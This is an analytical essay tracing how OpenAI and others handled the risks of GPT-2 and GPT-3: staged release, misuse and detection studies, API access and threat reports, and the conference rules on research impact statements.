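One of the partners, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, tested whether GPT-2 could produce propaganda. Its researchers fine-tuned the model separately on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts, then generated about 50 passages from each version, beginning with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The passages quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary, and software could largely sort them by ideology. The imitation sometimes failed. For example, the white supremacist version produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently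 because a manifesto in its training text set out such arguments in order to rebut them. The study showed that an extremist with some technical skill could produce large amounts of such text. It did not test whether the text would persuade anyone, or whether it would help groups that already had plenty of propaganda.

The University of Oregon studied bias in GPT-2, and OpenAI ran its own small tests, in which staff read at least 100 continuations of each prompt. They found, for example, that GPT-2 usually described "the criminal" as a man. OpenAI documented such biases for users, but its reasons for holding the model back were almost entirely about misuse.

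### Whether readers believed the text

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people found GPT-2's news stories credible. They had each of the three larger versions of the model continue the opening of a real *New York Times* article 20 times, then chose the three or four most readable results. (Another footnote in the November report gives the selection as two or three out of 25.) Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger models was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article. Results varied between groups of readers. In August, OpenAI had reported that one group found the synthetic articles credible 72% of the time and the real ones 83%.

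These figures describe GPT-2 with a human editor who discards most of its output. OpenAI intended this setup to model a propaganda office, and it is realistic, but such an office would have to pay the editor. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study without one. They had each model write 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about a North Korean ship, and used a program to remove stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

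The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. If the rescaling was linear, 6.91 corresponds to almost 3 out of 4 on each question. Readers often excused mistakes if the story seemed plausible, though one objected that the United States and North Korea had apparently fought two long nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news in their written comments, but none suggested that a machine had written the story.

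OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest models in support of the final release, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference was not statistically significant, but Kreps and McCain expected it to become so with more readers, and the largest model received 19 perfect scores compared with 14 for the next largest. Comparing each model only with its predecessor is also a problem, because a developer could take many small steps that each seem harmless and end up releasing a model it would never have released in a single step.

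### Whether software could detect it

OpenAI's first detector was deliberately simple and used only the words and pairs of words in a passage to classify it as written by a person or by GPT-2. Half the test passages were synthetic, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. Accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest when GPT-2 was limited to its 40 most likely next words, which makes its writing more predictable.

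For the final release, OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to recognise GPT-2's writing. The detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest model. But a detector trained only on text in which each word came from the 40 most likely options did no better than chance when GPT-2 could choose any word. Training on more varied text largely solved this problem, though someone trying to avoid detection could still change the sampling settings or fine-tune the model.

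Even 95% accuracy is too low for detecting synthetic text on a large website. Suppose users post a million messages, 1% of them synthetic, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic messages but also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones, so only about one in six flagged messages is synthetic. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten would be. OpenAI said in August that a working system would probably need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

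Platforms can also check information other than the text, such as how quickly an account posts or which accounts share an IP address. Solaiman and colleagues argued that these checks would remain useful however well machines could write. The checks were probably their best reason for optimism, because the large platforms were already using them.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

Many specialists in language processing disliked the February announcement. The next day, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarized their view that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate hype. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous because its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous record.

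Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual i-th word, and N is the number of words. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On the Wikipedia test GPT-2 improved only slightly, scoring 17.48 compared with 18.3 for the best earlier model. But on LAMBADA, where predicting the last word of a passage requires understanding the whole passage, perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6. The typical probability given to the correct word rose from about 1% to nearly 12%. Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, pointed to this result in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Someone writing fake articles would also want text that stays coherent over a long passage.

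The specialists were right that GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an existing model. That affects how much scientific credit it deserves, but a phishing email is no less dangerous when the method used to write it is old.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the same online magazine, made a better argument in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang thought that none of GPT-2's samples was good enough for direct misuse. In the famous sample about unicorns, for instance, the animals are named after their single horn but described as four-horned in the next sentence. Zhang also distinguished deceptive technologies from destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, because knowing about a technology helps protect people only from the deceptive kind. People who know about Photoshop, for example, are harder to fool with a doctored photograph. On this view, the best defence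 against GPT-2 was to let everyone see what it could do.

Zelikman replied that the text did not need to stay coherent for long. A company that wanted to fake public support for a policy could post thousands of short, varied, plausible comments. Zelikman also doubted that people could be as sceptical of text as easily as they had been of photographs, because they use written and spoken language to communicate almost everything. If any comment might be fake, websites might have to verify users' identities, or people might trust only those they already knew.

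The disagreement over what to do was narrower than the titles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date. Zhang added a correction after learning that the essay had linked to the wrong page of samples and that GPT-2's unselected writing was much closer to the selected examples than Zhang had thought.

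The accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity is harder to settle. Shevlane points out that a lab can hardly warn about a new ability without also claiming credit for it, since its novelty makes it both impressive and risky. OpenAI's staff said they did want attention, but for a change in publishing habits. This fits their public statement that the decision was an experiment, although someone who read only the headlines could easily have concluded that OpenAI considered GPT-2 itself a grave danger.

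### The attempts to replicate GPT-2

Withholding a model achieves little if somebody else can build it. The day after the announcement, Howard estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. GPT-1 had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, so a model ten times as large would need about 80. Renting them would cost around $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with mistakes. A foreign government planning to influence an election could easily afford that, but a small organisation might not. Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

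In June, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of the largest model and a plan to publish it. Leahy had spent roughly 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 of free computing from Google. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, called to explain how governments used disinformation, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then argued instead that GPT-2 itself was probably not very harmful, but that the field would one day need a habit of caution, which Leahy could help or hinder. Leahy decided not to publish. In any case, the copy performed "significantly worse" than the original, as Leahy acknowledged in a post with the addendum *Evaluation of My Model*.

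Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their replica of GPT-2 in August. On standard tests it was generally slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the second largest. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google to train ten models, and the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have replicated GPT-2 for less than $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and let users choose the style of the text, including the style of an online conspiracy theory forum.

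Google had a commercial reason to help, according to Gokaslan. Code for training a large model has to suit particular hardware, so every project that used Google's chips made it easier for the next one to do the same. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which had a similar incentive, published the code but not the weights for a model more than five times the size of GPT-2.

Other companies cooperated with OpenAI. Hugging Face, though committed to open publication, said it would not release a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 also held back, although it thought the worry about fake news was overblown. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet released a full-size model, though one group later did.

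### Did defenders need the model?

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI objected to staged release on different grounds. Between April and late May, they built Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but trained on news articles. Users could steer what it wrote by giving it a headline and a web address. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team also trained versions of Grover to recognise synthetic news, and the largest did so with 92% accuracy.

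Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against a good generator is the generator itself, so researchers need access to it. They had asked OpenAI for access to GPT-2. According to Zellers, OpenAI offered only a demonstration of one of the smaller versions and would not let them change how its words were selected. They therefore could not have studied an attacker who did change this. Zellers and colleagues withheld their own largest model from the public until September but sent it to researchers who asked. Zellers told Shevlane that the check on applicants was an online search for their names.

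OpenAI replied that publishing a generator helps attackers as well as defenders, and that detectors make mistakes. Its experiments also cast doubt on the claim that the generator makes the best detector, because RoBERTa, which does not generate text, consistently outperformed a version of GPT-2 with the same capacity. To train RoBERTa as a detector, defenders needed a lot of GPT-2's output but not the model itself, and OpenAI had published a large collection of that output in May.

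That answer works only if attackers use the model as released. Grover's detector missed most of the text from models that the Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned to produce extremist writing. It still recognised human writing almost perfectly, so a platform could suspect a network of accounts if even 1% or 2% of its posts were flagged. But the researchers had to fine-tune the model to discover this weakness, which OpenAI's collection alone could not have revealed.

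Zellers and colleagues therefore had a good case for giving more researchers access to the weights. The case for giving them to everybody is weaker. Zellers partly conceded this when Shevlane asked whether handing out machine guns along with bulletproof vests would make people safer, and favored giving access to researchers. OpenAI had accepted the same principle by working with partners, but it chose only four institutions, and their agreements took extensive negotiation. The restrictions also had a drawback for OpenAI, since the Grover team and the Brown students both built their own models after failing to get the access they wanted.

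### How much the delay achieved

OpenAI waited nine months before releasing the largest GPT-2 model in November. Shevlane estimates that people could download a similar model after about four to seven months. By November, similar models had been online for weeks or months, and Cameron acknowledged that this contributed to the decision to release the largest GPT-2.

Nobody can say with confidence whether the delay prevented any harm, because nobody knows what people would have done with the full model in February. The closest thing to a test is the period after August, when the Brown model was available and OpenAI was still monitoring forums. OpenAI found no significant move towards misuse, which suggests that less skilled attackers had not been waiting for a better model. But the period was short, and OpenAI could see only public discussions. If somebody had posted synthetic comments without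 discussing it publicly, the detectors of the time might well have missed them.

The delay cannot have done much to stop the most capable attackers, since a government could train its own model. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that staged release would mainly affect attackers with low or moderate skill. On the available evidence, the delay probably prevented little serious harm in 2019, because the people it could stop showed little ability to cause such harm.

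OpenAI also hoped the staged release would give people time to prepare. Researchers used that time to build and test detectors, and learned that fine-tuning could defeat them. Solaiman and colleagues hoped the public would become more sceptical of what it read, but they did not measure whether this happened.

There is better evidence that the staged release influenced other developers. In early 2020, Google and Microsoft each announced a large language model without releasing the weights. Google cited safety and bias, and Cameron told Shevlane that Microsoft had been concerned about the risks of generated text. Shevlane could not interview the people who built either model, so it is hard to separate OpenAI's influence from worries about bad publicity. Companies could also withhold models more easily than universities could, because they already reviewed papers before publication and could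 tell employees not to release a model.

In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues thought it was still hard to get GPT-2 to produce convincing messages reliably without much human supervision. They expected that someone would eventually offer an easy public interface for generating text at scale, and called this a substantial threat because it would let unskilled people misuse the technology. In 2020, OpenAI opened its own interface for GPT-3, with rules and monitoring.

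## The GPT-3 paper and access through an API in 2020

OpenAI had discussed the dangers of GPT-2 mostly in blog posts and a separate report. The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), included about five pages on misuse, bias and energy use. A few weeks later, OpenAI began letting outsiders use GPT-3 over the internet without releasing its weights.

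GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and users could set it a task with a written prompt alone. OpenAI deliberately gave the paper little publicity when it came out in May 2020. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that staff had delayed it for months and then released "a really big, dull paper", because they worried about speeding up the arrival of much more general AI.

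### Misuse as a security problem

Misuse is hard to foresee because it often involves using a model in a setting its designers never considered. Brown and colleagues therefore borrowed the approach of security risk assessment, which assesses risk by combining likelihood and impact. They examined possible misuses, the people who might attempt them, and those people's incentives.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" listed more misuses than OpenAI had for GPT-2. Besides misinformation, spam and phishing, it included fraudulent student essays, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and pretexting, in which a fraudster invents a story to win someone's trust. Many of these activities need people who can write well, so a model that writes well could make them cheaper and more effective.

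To learn who might attempt misuse, OpenAI continued to monitor forums where people discussed disinformation, malware and fraud. Discussion surged after the GPT-2 announcement, but since then OpenAI had found fewer experiments and no successful use. Brown and colleagues concluded that people with low or moderate skill did not pose an immediate threat, though much more reliable models could change that.

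State-backed groups don't usually plan in public, so OpenAI asked professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had noticed no change in the kinds of operation that might benefit from language models. They thought such groups might not find the models worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling their output were still immature. This gave OpenAI some evidence on the most capable attackers, which it had admitted in 2019 that it lacked. But analysts can only report on operations that someone has noticed, and an operation could have used well-written synthetic text without anybody knowing.

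Brown and colleagues argued that the incentive to misuse a language model depends partly on how reliable its output is. They imagined a disinformation bot on social media that writes coherently 99% of the time and produces nonsense the other 1%. Its operator would need fewer people than before, but someone would still have to filter the output, which limits how far the operation can grow.

An operator using the bot to produce 10,000 posts a day would get about 100 that are nonsense. A person would have to read all 10,000 to find them, which at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours of work a day. Writing the posts by hand, at two minutes each, would take 333 hours. The bot removes more than nine-tenths of the labour, but the number of readers needed still grows in proportion to the number of posts.

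The example assumes that a nonsensical post would harm the operation. This is plausible for a covert campaign, where one strange message could expose a whole network of accounts, but a spammer might send everything without checking it. Readers in the GPT-2 experiments had also forgiven many mistakes when a story seemed plausible. The need for people to filter the output probably limited some attackers and mattered little to others, and the paper doesn't distinguish between them.

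Specialists also disagreed about the cost of producing disinformation. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised a workshop on GPT-3 held in October 2020. Some participants thought human labour might remain cheaper than automation, while others thought automation would be far cheaper than training and paying writers. They agreed that someone should measure the costs.

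Brown and colleagues ended by predicting that researchers would eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to be of more interest to malicious users. They gave no date. They also did not estimate how much damage any misuse would do, which was the last step of the method they had borrowed. In their section on harm, they did not recommend who should have access to GPT-3.

### Could people recognise GPT-3's news articles?

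The paper's main experiment on a dangerous ability appears among the test results, well before the discussion of harm. Brown and colleagues took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site newser.com and had GPT-3 and smaller models write articles of about 200 words to go with them. GPT-3's prompt also included three real news articles, because without them it often treated the headline as a tweet and wrote replies to it. A program selected the outputs, so no one could pick the best ones.

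For each model, about 80 people in the United States read a mixture of real and synthetic articles and judged whether a human or a machine had written each one. The accuracy figures exclude "I don't know" answers, and guessing would give 50%. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers included a deliberately bad model, and accuracy in that condition was 86%. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest ordinary model, with 125 million parameters, and 55% for one with 13 billion. For GPT-3 it was 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 54%.

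Readers correctly identified GPT-3's most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, as machine-written only 12% of the time. For the least convincing, about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's choice of tuxedo, they were right 61% of the time. A second experiment used 12 world news stories from Reuters and synthetic articles that averaged about 500 words. Readers' accuracy was again 52% for GPT-3's articles, compared with 88% for those from the deliberately bad control model.

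This experiment gave stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2, because it used articles that no human had selected and compared them directly with real ones. It tested only whether readers could tell that a machine had written an article, and did not measure whether the articles changed anyone's mind. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines and often got facts wrong. A reader outside the experiment could discover these errors by looking the story up.

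Brown and colleagues presented the same result as a measure of GPT-3's writing quality in the test results and as "a concerning milestone" in the section on misuse.

### Bias and energy use

The GPT-3 paper devotes more space to bias than to misuse, although bias was a minor concern when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Brown and colleagues gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared how likely it was to continue with a male word, such as "man", or a female one. Of the 388 occupations tested, 83% were more likely to be followed by a male word, including legislator, banker and sheriff. Nurse, midwife and receptionist were more likely to be followed by a female word.

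They summarised the lean by averaging a logarithm over all the occupations:

bias = average of log(P(female) / P(male))

A score of 0 would mean no average lean toward male or female words. GPT-3 scored −1.11, which, if the logarithm is natural, means that female words were typically about a third as likely as male ones. When the prompts added "competent", as in "The competent detective was a", the score fell to −2.14, which would mean female words were about an eighth as likely. Adding "incompetent" instead gave −1.15, close to the original score.

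To study how the models portrayed race and religion, the researchers generated 800 passages from each prompt and examined the words in them. Words accompanying "Black" had the lowest sentiment score in five of the seven models tested. "Violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. Brown and colleagues cautioned that their prompts had pushed the models to talk about race, and that a passage about slavery would score as negative whatever attitude it expressed.

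The GPT-3 paper assessed misuse and bias by different methods. For misuse, it examined people outside the lab and their motives, with few numbers. For bias, it measured the model's output but didn't consider which products might use the model, who would be affected or how badly. The occupational bias could do more damage if a recruiter used GPT-3 to sort applications than if a novelist used it to write, but the 83% figure is the same in both cases. Neither analysis combined likelihood with impact, so a reader can't tell which problem is larger.

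Brown and colleagues discussed energy only briefly. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with tens for the largest GPT-2. (One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day.) Once trained, the model could generate 100 pages for about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of electricity. They argued that people should average the resources used in training over everything the model later does. That is reasonable, but they reported those resources in calculations rather than electricity and didn't forecast how much people would use GPT-3, so nobody could do this calculation from their figures.

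### What access through an API changed

An API, or application programming interface, lets one piece of software send requests to another. Through OpenAI's API, customers could send text to GPT-3, which ran on OpenAI's servers, and receive the model's text in return. According to Shevlane, the API began around January 2020 as an internal research tool, and staff soon saw that it might make a product. The API gave OpenAI control over misuse, but it was also part of a commercial plan, so that control may not have been the reason for offering it.

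Developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application built on GPT-3. OpenAI rejected applications that posted to social media, dealt with politics or gave users nearly unrestricted access to the model. It also used software to look for prohibited content, because by March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, too many for people to read.

Shevlane identifies two advantages of API access over staged release. The first is that OpenAI could judge each use separately. Releasing a smaller GPT-2 had given novelists and spammers the same weakened model, whereas with the API OpenAI could serve novelists and refuse spammers. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 also treated medical diagnosis, sorting tweets by political sentiment and extracting personal information as risky, none of which it had raised over GPT-2. Shevlane suggests that the list of concerns grew partly because people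 pay most attention to risks they can act on, but acknowledges that GPT-3 was also more capable and that OpenAI had had longer to think.

The second advantage was that OpenAI could revise its decisions after release. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so OpenAI had to predict the effects of each GPT-2 release beforehand. With GPT-3, it could offer the largest model immediately, watch what customers did, and change the rules or close accounts if needed. OpenAI later called this "iterative deployment", and its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this approach with the "outsized caution" of the GPT-2 decision.

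Shevlane describes two incidents that give an idea of how well this worked. In April 2021, OpenAI's monitoring detected players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI, which had not expected this, asked the game's makers to add a filter. They did, and players then complained about privacy and about false alarms over phrases like "8-year-old laptop".

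The other case went unnoticed. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, persuaded a doctoral student with access to GPT-3 to run prompts for a self-help blog. Porr published roughly one generated post a day for two weeks without saying that GPT-3 had written them, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. Porr ended the experiment himself. The text contained nothing forbidden, and OpenAI couldn't see from its servers that Porr was deceiving readers by posting it on his blog.

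### Objections to the API

As with GPT-2, OpenAI could control access to GPT-3's capabilities only until someone else released an equivalent model. Tamkin and colleagues report that participants at the October 2020 workshop thought developers might have six to nine months before others caught up. By February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, no freely available model of its size had appeared. The largest replica from the volunteer group EleutherAI was about a ninth as big. Several companies had built comparable models but kept them private or sold access under rules similar to OpenAI's. Shevlane attributes the delay mainly to the cost of computing.

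One objection to API access is that if only a few companies can afford to train such models, and each decides who may use its own, they gain a great deal of power. Shevlane accepts this but argues that governments would find APIs easier to regulate than downloads, because an official who wants to stop a harmful application can go to one provider that can see thousands of customers, instead of searching the whole market. Cameron agreed that small companies shouldn't be making such decisions, but said OpenAI had to because there was no decent regulation. Shevlane's argument depends on governments stepping in. Until they do, the provider writes the rules, and it has a reason not to tighten them, since banning a use it once allowed would hurt paying customers.

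Researchers had more practical complaints. Academics used the API to test GPT-3's truthfulness and its bias against Muslims, and outside users got better computer code out of it than OpenAI's own staff had. But monthly quotas limited researchers' experiments. They couldn't inspect the model's weights or internal activity, and without the training data they couldn't easily tell whether a clever answer was new or copied. Shevlane thinks some of these limits could be removed, for example by letting researchers search the data without downloading it.

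Leahy made the more basic objection that nearly all the damage came from publishing the paper, because it showed other laboratories that making models bigger worked. An API can't restrict that knowledge, but it is still a good answer to direct misuse of GPT-3, which is the problem the paper's section on misuse describes.

### The misuse OpenAI found by 2022

In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that after almost two years of API access, it had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, for purposes that went far beyond disinformation. Its rules and monitoring had initially concentrated on problems such as misleading political content. It had underestimated or missed other misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

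OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output as a safeguard, because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long articles by hand. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to think short posts that spread misleading material or make it look popular might be the greater danger. The experiments in the GPT-3 paper had tested articles of 200 and 500 words.

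OpenAI could correct this mistake because it still controlled access, which is good evidence for the API's main advantage. The evidence about misuse is weaker, because OpenAI gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases and no total number of users to compare them with. It was also describing its own product, and could count only the misuse it had caught. But it admitted that it had been slow where it lacked a clear policy, and said that existing academic tests often didn't reflect the problems it saw in practice.

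### The 2020 forecast and the threat reports of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI now publishes regular reports on people it bans, most of whom use its chatbot, ChatGPT. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in under two years, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Malicious users had become more interested, as Brown and colleagues predicted. But OpenAI describes groups adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new operations around it.

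OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that can be compared with the imaginary bot. The scammers, very likely based in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered those who clicked. On the messaging service Telegram, human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside automated replies, and a "mentor" then pressed the victim for larger and larger payments. The scammers relied most on automation at first contact, where an odd reply would do the least harm to the scam. They also used ChatGPT for translation, accounts and daily reports on each victim, routine office work that the 2020 list of misuses hadn't included. OpenAI thought the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but much of its evidence came from the scammers' own messages, which it couldn't verify.

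Influence campaigns used the kind of short posts that OpenAI had come to worry about. A network linked to the Russian group Rybar had ChatGPT write batches of comments for accounts on X and Telegram. Some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to how popular the accounts were. For these campaigns, finding an audience seems to have mattered more than good writing, which the 2020 analysis had treated as the bottleneck.

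Results have varied since. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against American data centres that drew no meaningful attention beyond its own accounts. In October, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that had set up a fake think-tank in Latin America and hired local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, it was the first operation in these reports to reach the second-highest level on a scale of impact, because politicians in several countries had probably responded to it. The operation still relied on people to interview experts and write reports.

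The February 2026 report also describes a limit on what a provider can prevent by refusing to help. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The report says the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and ran AI models on its own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor them or shut them off.

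## Conference rules on impact statements since 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS began to require an impact statement, a passage on the work's possible effects on society. Brown and colleagues presented the GPT-3 paper there that year. The rule applied to all papers, from those on language models to those proving theorems about training. Other conferences followed with their own rules, while NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. Under the current NeurIPS and ICML rules, researchers presenting very general methods can skip most of the discussion of societal effects.

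Conferences have considerable power over AI researchers because the field publishes mainly through them. Job advertisements often ask for papers at particular conferences, as Shevlane points out, and company laboratories sometimes consider publications when deciding on promotions. Organisers who require impact statements for publication can therefore expect to receive them, though getting thoughtful ones has been harder.

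### The 2018 proposal and the 2020 rule

Universities already had ethics boards, but these review how researchers treat the people who take part in a study. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) explain in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* that the boards purposely exclude any danger the findings might pose to society, and that the law often requires them to.

In a March 2018 blog post, "It's Time to Do Something", Brent Hecht and eleven co-authors proposed that authors discuss the harm their work might do as well as its benefits, and that peer reviewers examine both critically. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) infer that the proposal was meant to teach readers more about the possible effects of research and to lead researchers to look for ways to reduce the harmful ones.

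NeurIPS adopted a version of this idea for 2020. Authors had to discuss positive and negative outcomes in a section that did not count towards the page limit. Those whose work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application, could say the discussion was not applicable. NeurIPS suggested the wording "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." Technical reviewers could refer a paper to a team of ethics reviewers.

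Authors did not know how a bad statement would be penalized. NeurIPS promised on one web page that no reviewer would reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned in the call for papers that it might reject work on ethical grounds. These policies were compatible, since a paper with a careful statement can still raise ethical concerns. For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. Almost 90% of the submitters found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements, and more than 75% believed reviewers had ignored them. The great majority had spent less than two hours on theirs. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through online research groups and social media, so their respondents may not be representative of NeurIPS authors.

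### What authors wrote in 2020

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) analysed all 1,898 papers from the 2020 NeurIPS conference and found that the average impact statement was 169 words long. They treated any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones individually. They concluded that 185 papers, or 10%, had effectively opted out. Another reading of the 74 doubtful cases, such as a statement that a method "brings risk" with no further explanation, could put the share anywhere from about 7% to about 11%.

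Whether a paper opted out of the impact statement depended much more on its subject than on its authors' employers. About a quarter of the papers on theory and on optimisation opted out, compared with 2% of those on applications and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. By employer, 11% of papers written entirely at universities opted out, compared with 7% of those written entirely at companies. About three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement of some kind, although NeurIPS had said that very theoretical work did not need one.

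The GPT-3 paper had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. The rule probably had little effect on its length, since OpenAI had been writing about misuse since GPT-2, and some of the paper's co-authors mainly contributed analysis of threats, fairness or ethics. Statements in other language processing papers averaged 223 words, compared with only 166 in computer vision papers, even though that field includes face recognition and realistic image generation.

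Nanayakkara and colleagues read the papers' impact statements in random order, sorting passages into themes as they went. They stopped at 300 statements, when further reading was adding little, and counted how many addressed each main theme.

| Theme | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Generalisability | 15% |
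| Accuracy | 13% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Work and employment | 6% |
| Media, chiefly misinformation | 6% |

Many of these are technical merits, which authors often presented as benefits without saying who would gain from them. Not all the passages on bias concerned discrimination, as some authors meant statistical bias and others described how their work would reduce bias. Still, the rule evidently led many people to write about subjects they would otherwise have left out, since Birhane and colleagues had found no mention of negative effects in 98 of 100 influential earlier papers.

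Misuse is harder to measure. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how often authors mentioned malicious users, but found that they did so repeatedly. Ashurst and colleagues found the word "malicious" 113 times in the 1,898 statements, so at most 6% of the statements contained it. The share that discussed misuse could be higher, because people also write "misuse", "nefarious" or "fake news".

Most of the statements were vague about who might be affected and when. In the sample of 300, 64% mentioned somebody the work might affect, but often this was only a field such as healthcare. Only 10% mentioned timing, and most of those only distinguished immediate effects from distant ones. A few statements were much more specific, including one that worked through a method's consequences for parole decisions. One of the vaguest, in a paper on reinforcement learning, described the work's benefits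 and then noted that any such method might have military uses, adding, "Our work is no exception." It did not specify which military task the new method would make easier.

Theorists disagreed about whether their work had consequences to report. In 27 of the 300 statements, authors said or implied that their work was too theoretical to have foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In another 30, authors also described their work as theoretical but named possible effects, such as better tools for preventing leaks of private information.

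### The checklist and the statements of 2021

NeurIPS removed the requirement for a separate statement after one year. The organisers of the 2021 conference had consulted authors and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They introduced a checklist on responsible research, including items on reproducibility and on whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new material, but authors could use it for experiments instead.

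Many authors stopped writing statements. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, used software to search the 2,334 accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found statements in 768 (33%). They checked a dozen of the remaining papers by hand and found no discussion that the software had missed. With so small a sample, the software could still have missed statements in up to about a fifth of the rest, but even then fewer than half of the year's papers would have had one.

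Liu and colleagues then read a random 30% of the statements (231). Of these, 33 (14%) mentioned malicious or "adversarial" users. If the sample is typical, about 5% of all papers that year mentioned such users in an impact statement. Authors repeatedly mentioned deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, and one paper raised the possibility of biochemical weapons. These harms differ greatly in severity, and authors rarely tried to say how much their own paper added to any of them.

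Of the 231 statements, 26 proposed a way to reduce harm and five described one that had been put into practice. More often, the statements left the problem to future research or to practitioners, who were advised to take "caution" or "care". Some argued that the paper only shared the known problems of its field. One paper on clustering, for example, said that such methods in general raise issues of fairness and privacy and that its own work was not expected to create new ones.

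The clustering argument is reasonable for a single paper. But it relies on someone else having assessed clustering as a whole, and authors who made this argument usually did not point to such an assessment. Widder and Nafus found the same habit among engineers.

### What ethics reviewers changed

Ethics reviewers read only the papers that a technical reviewer had flagged. For 2021, Liu and colleagues could study 96 ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Another 215 flagged papers were rejected, and their ethics reviews stayed private. The public reviews therefore cover about a fifth of the flagged papers, and readers cannot tell from them how often ethical concerns contributed to a rejection.

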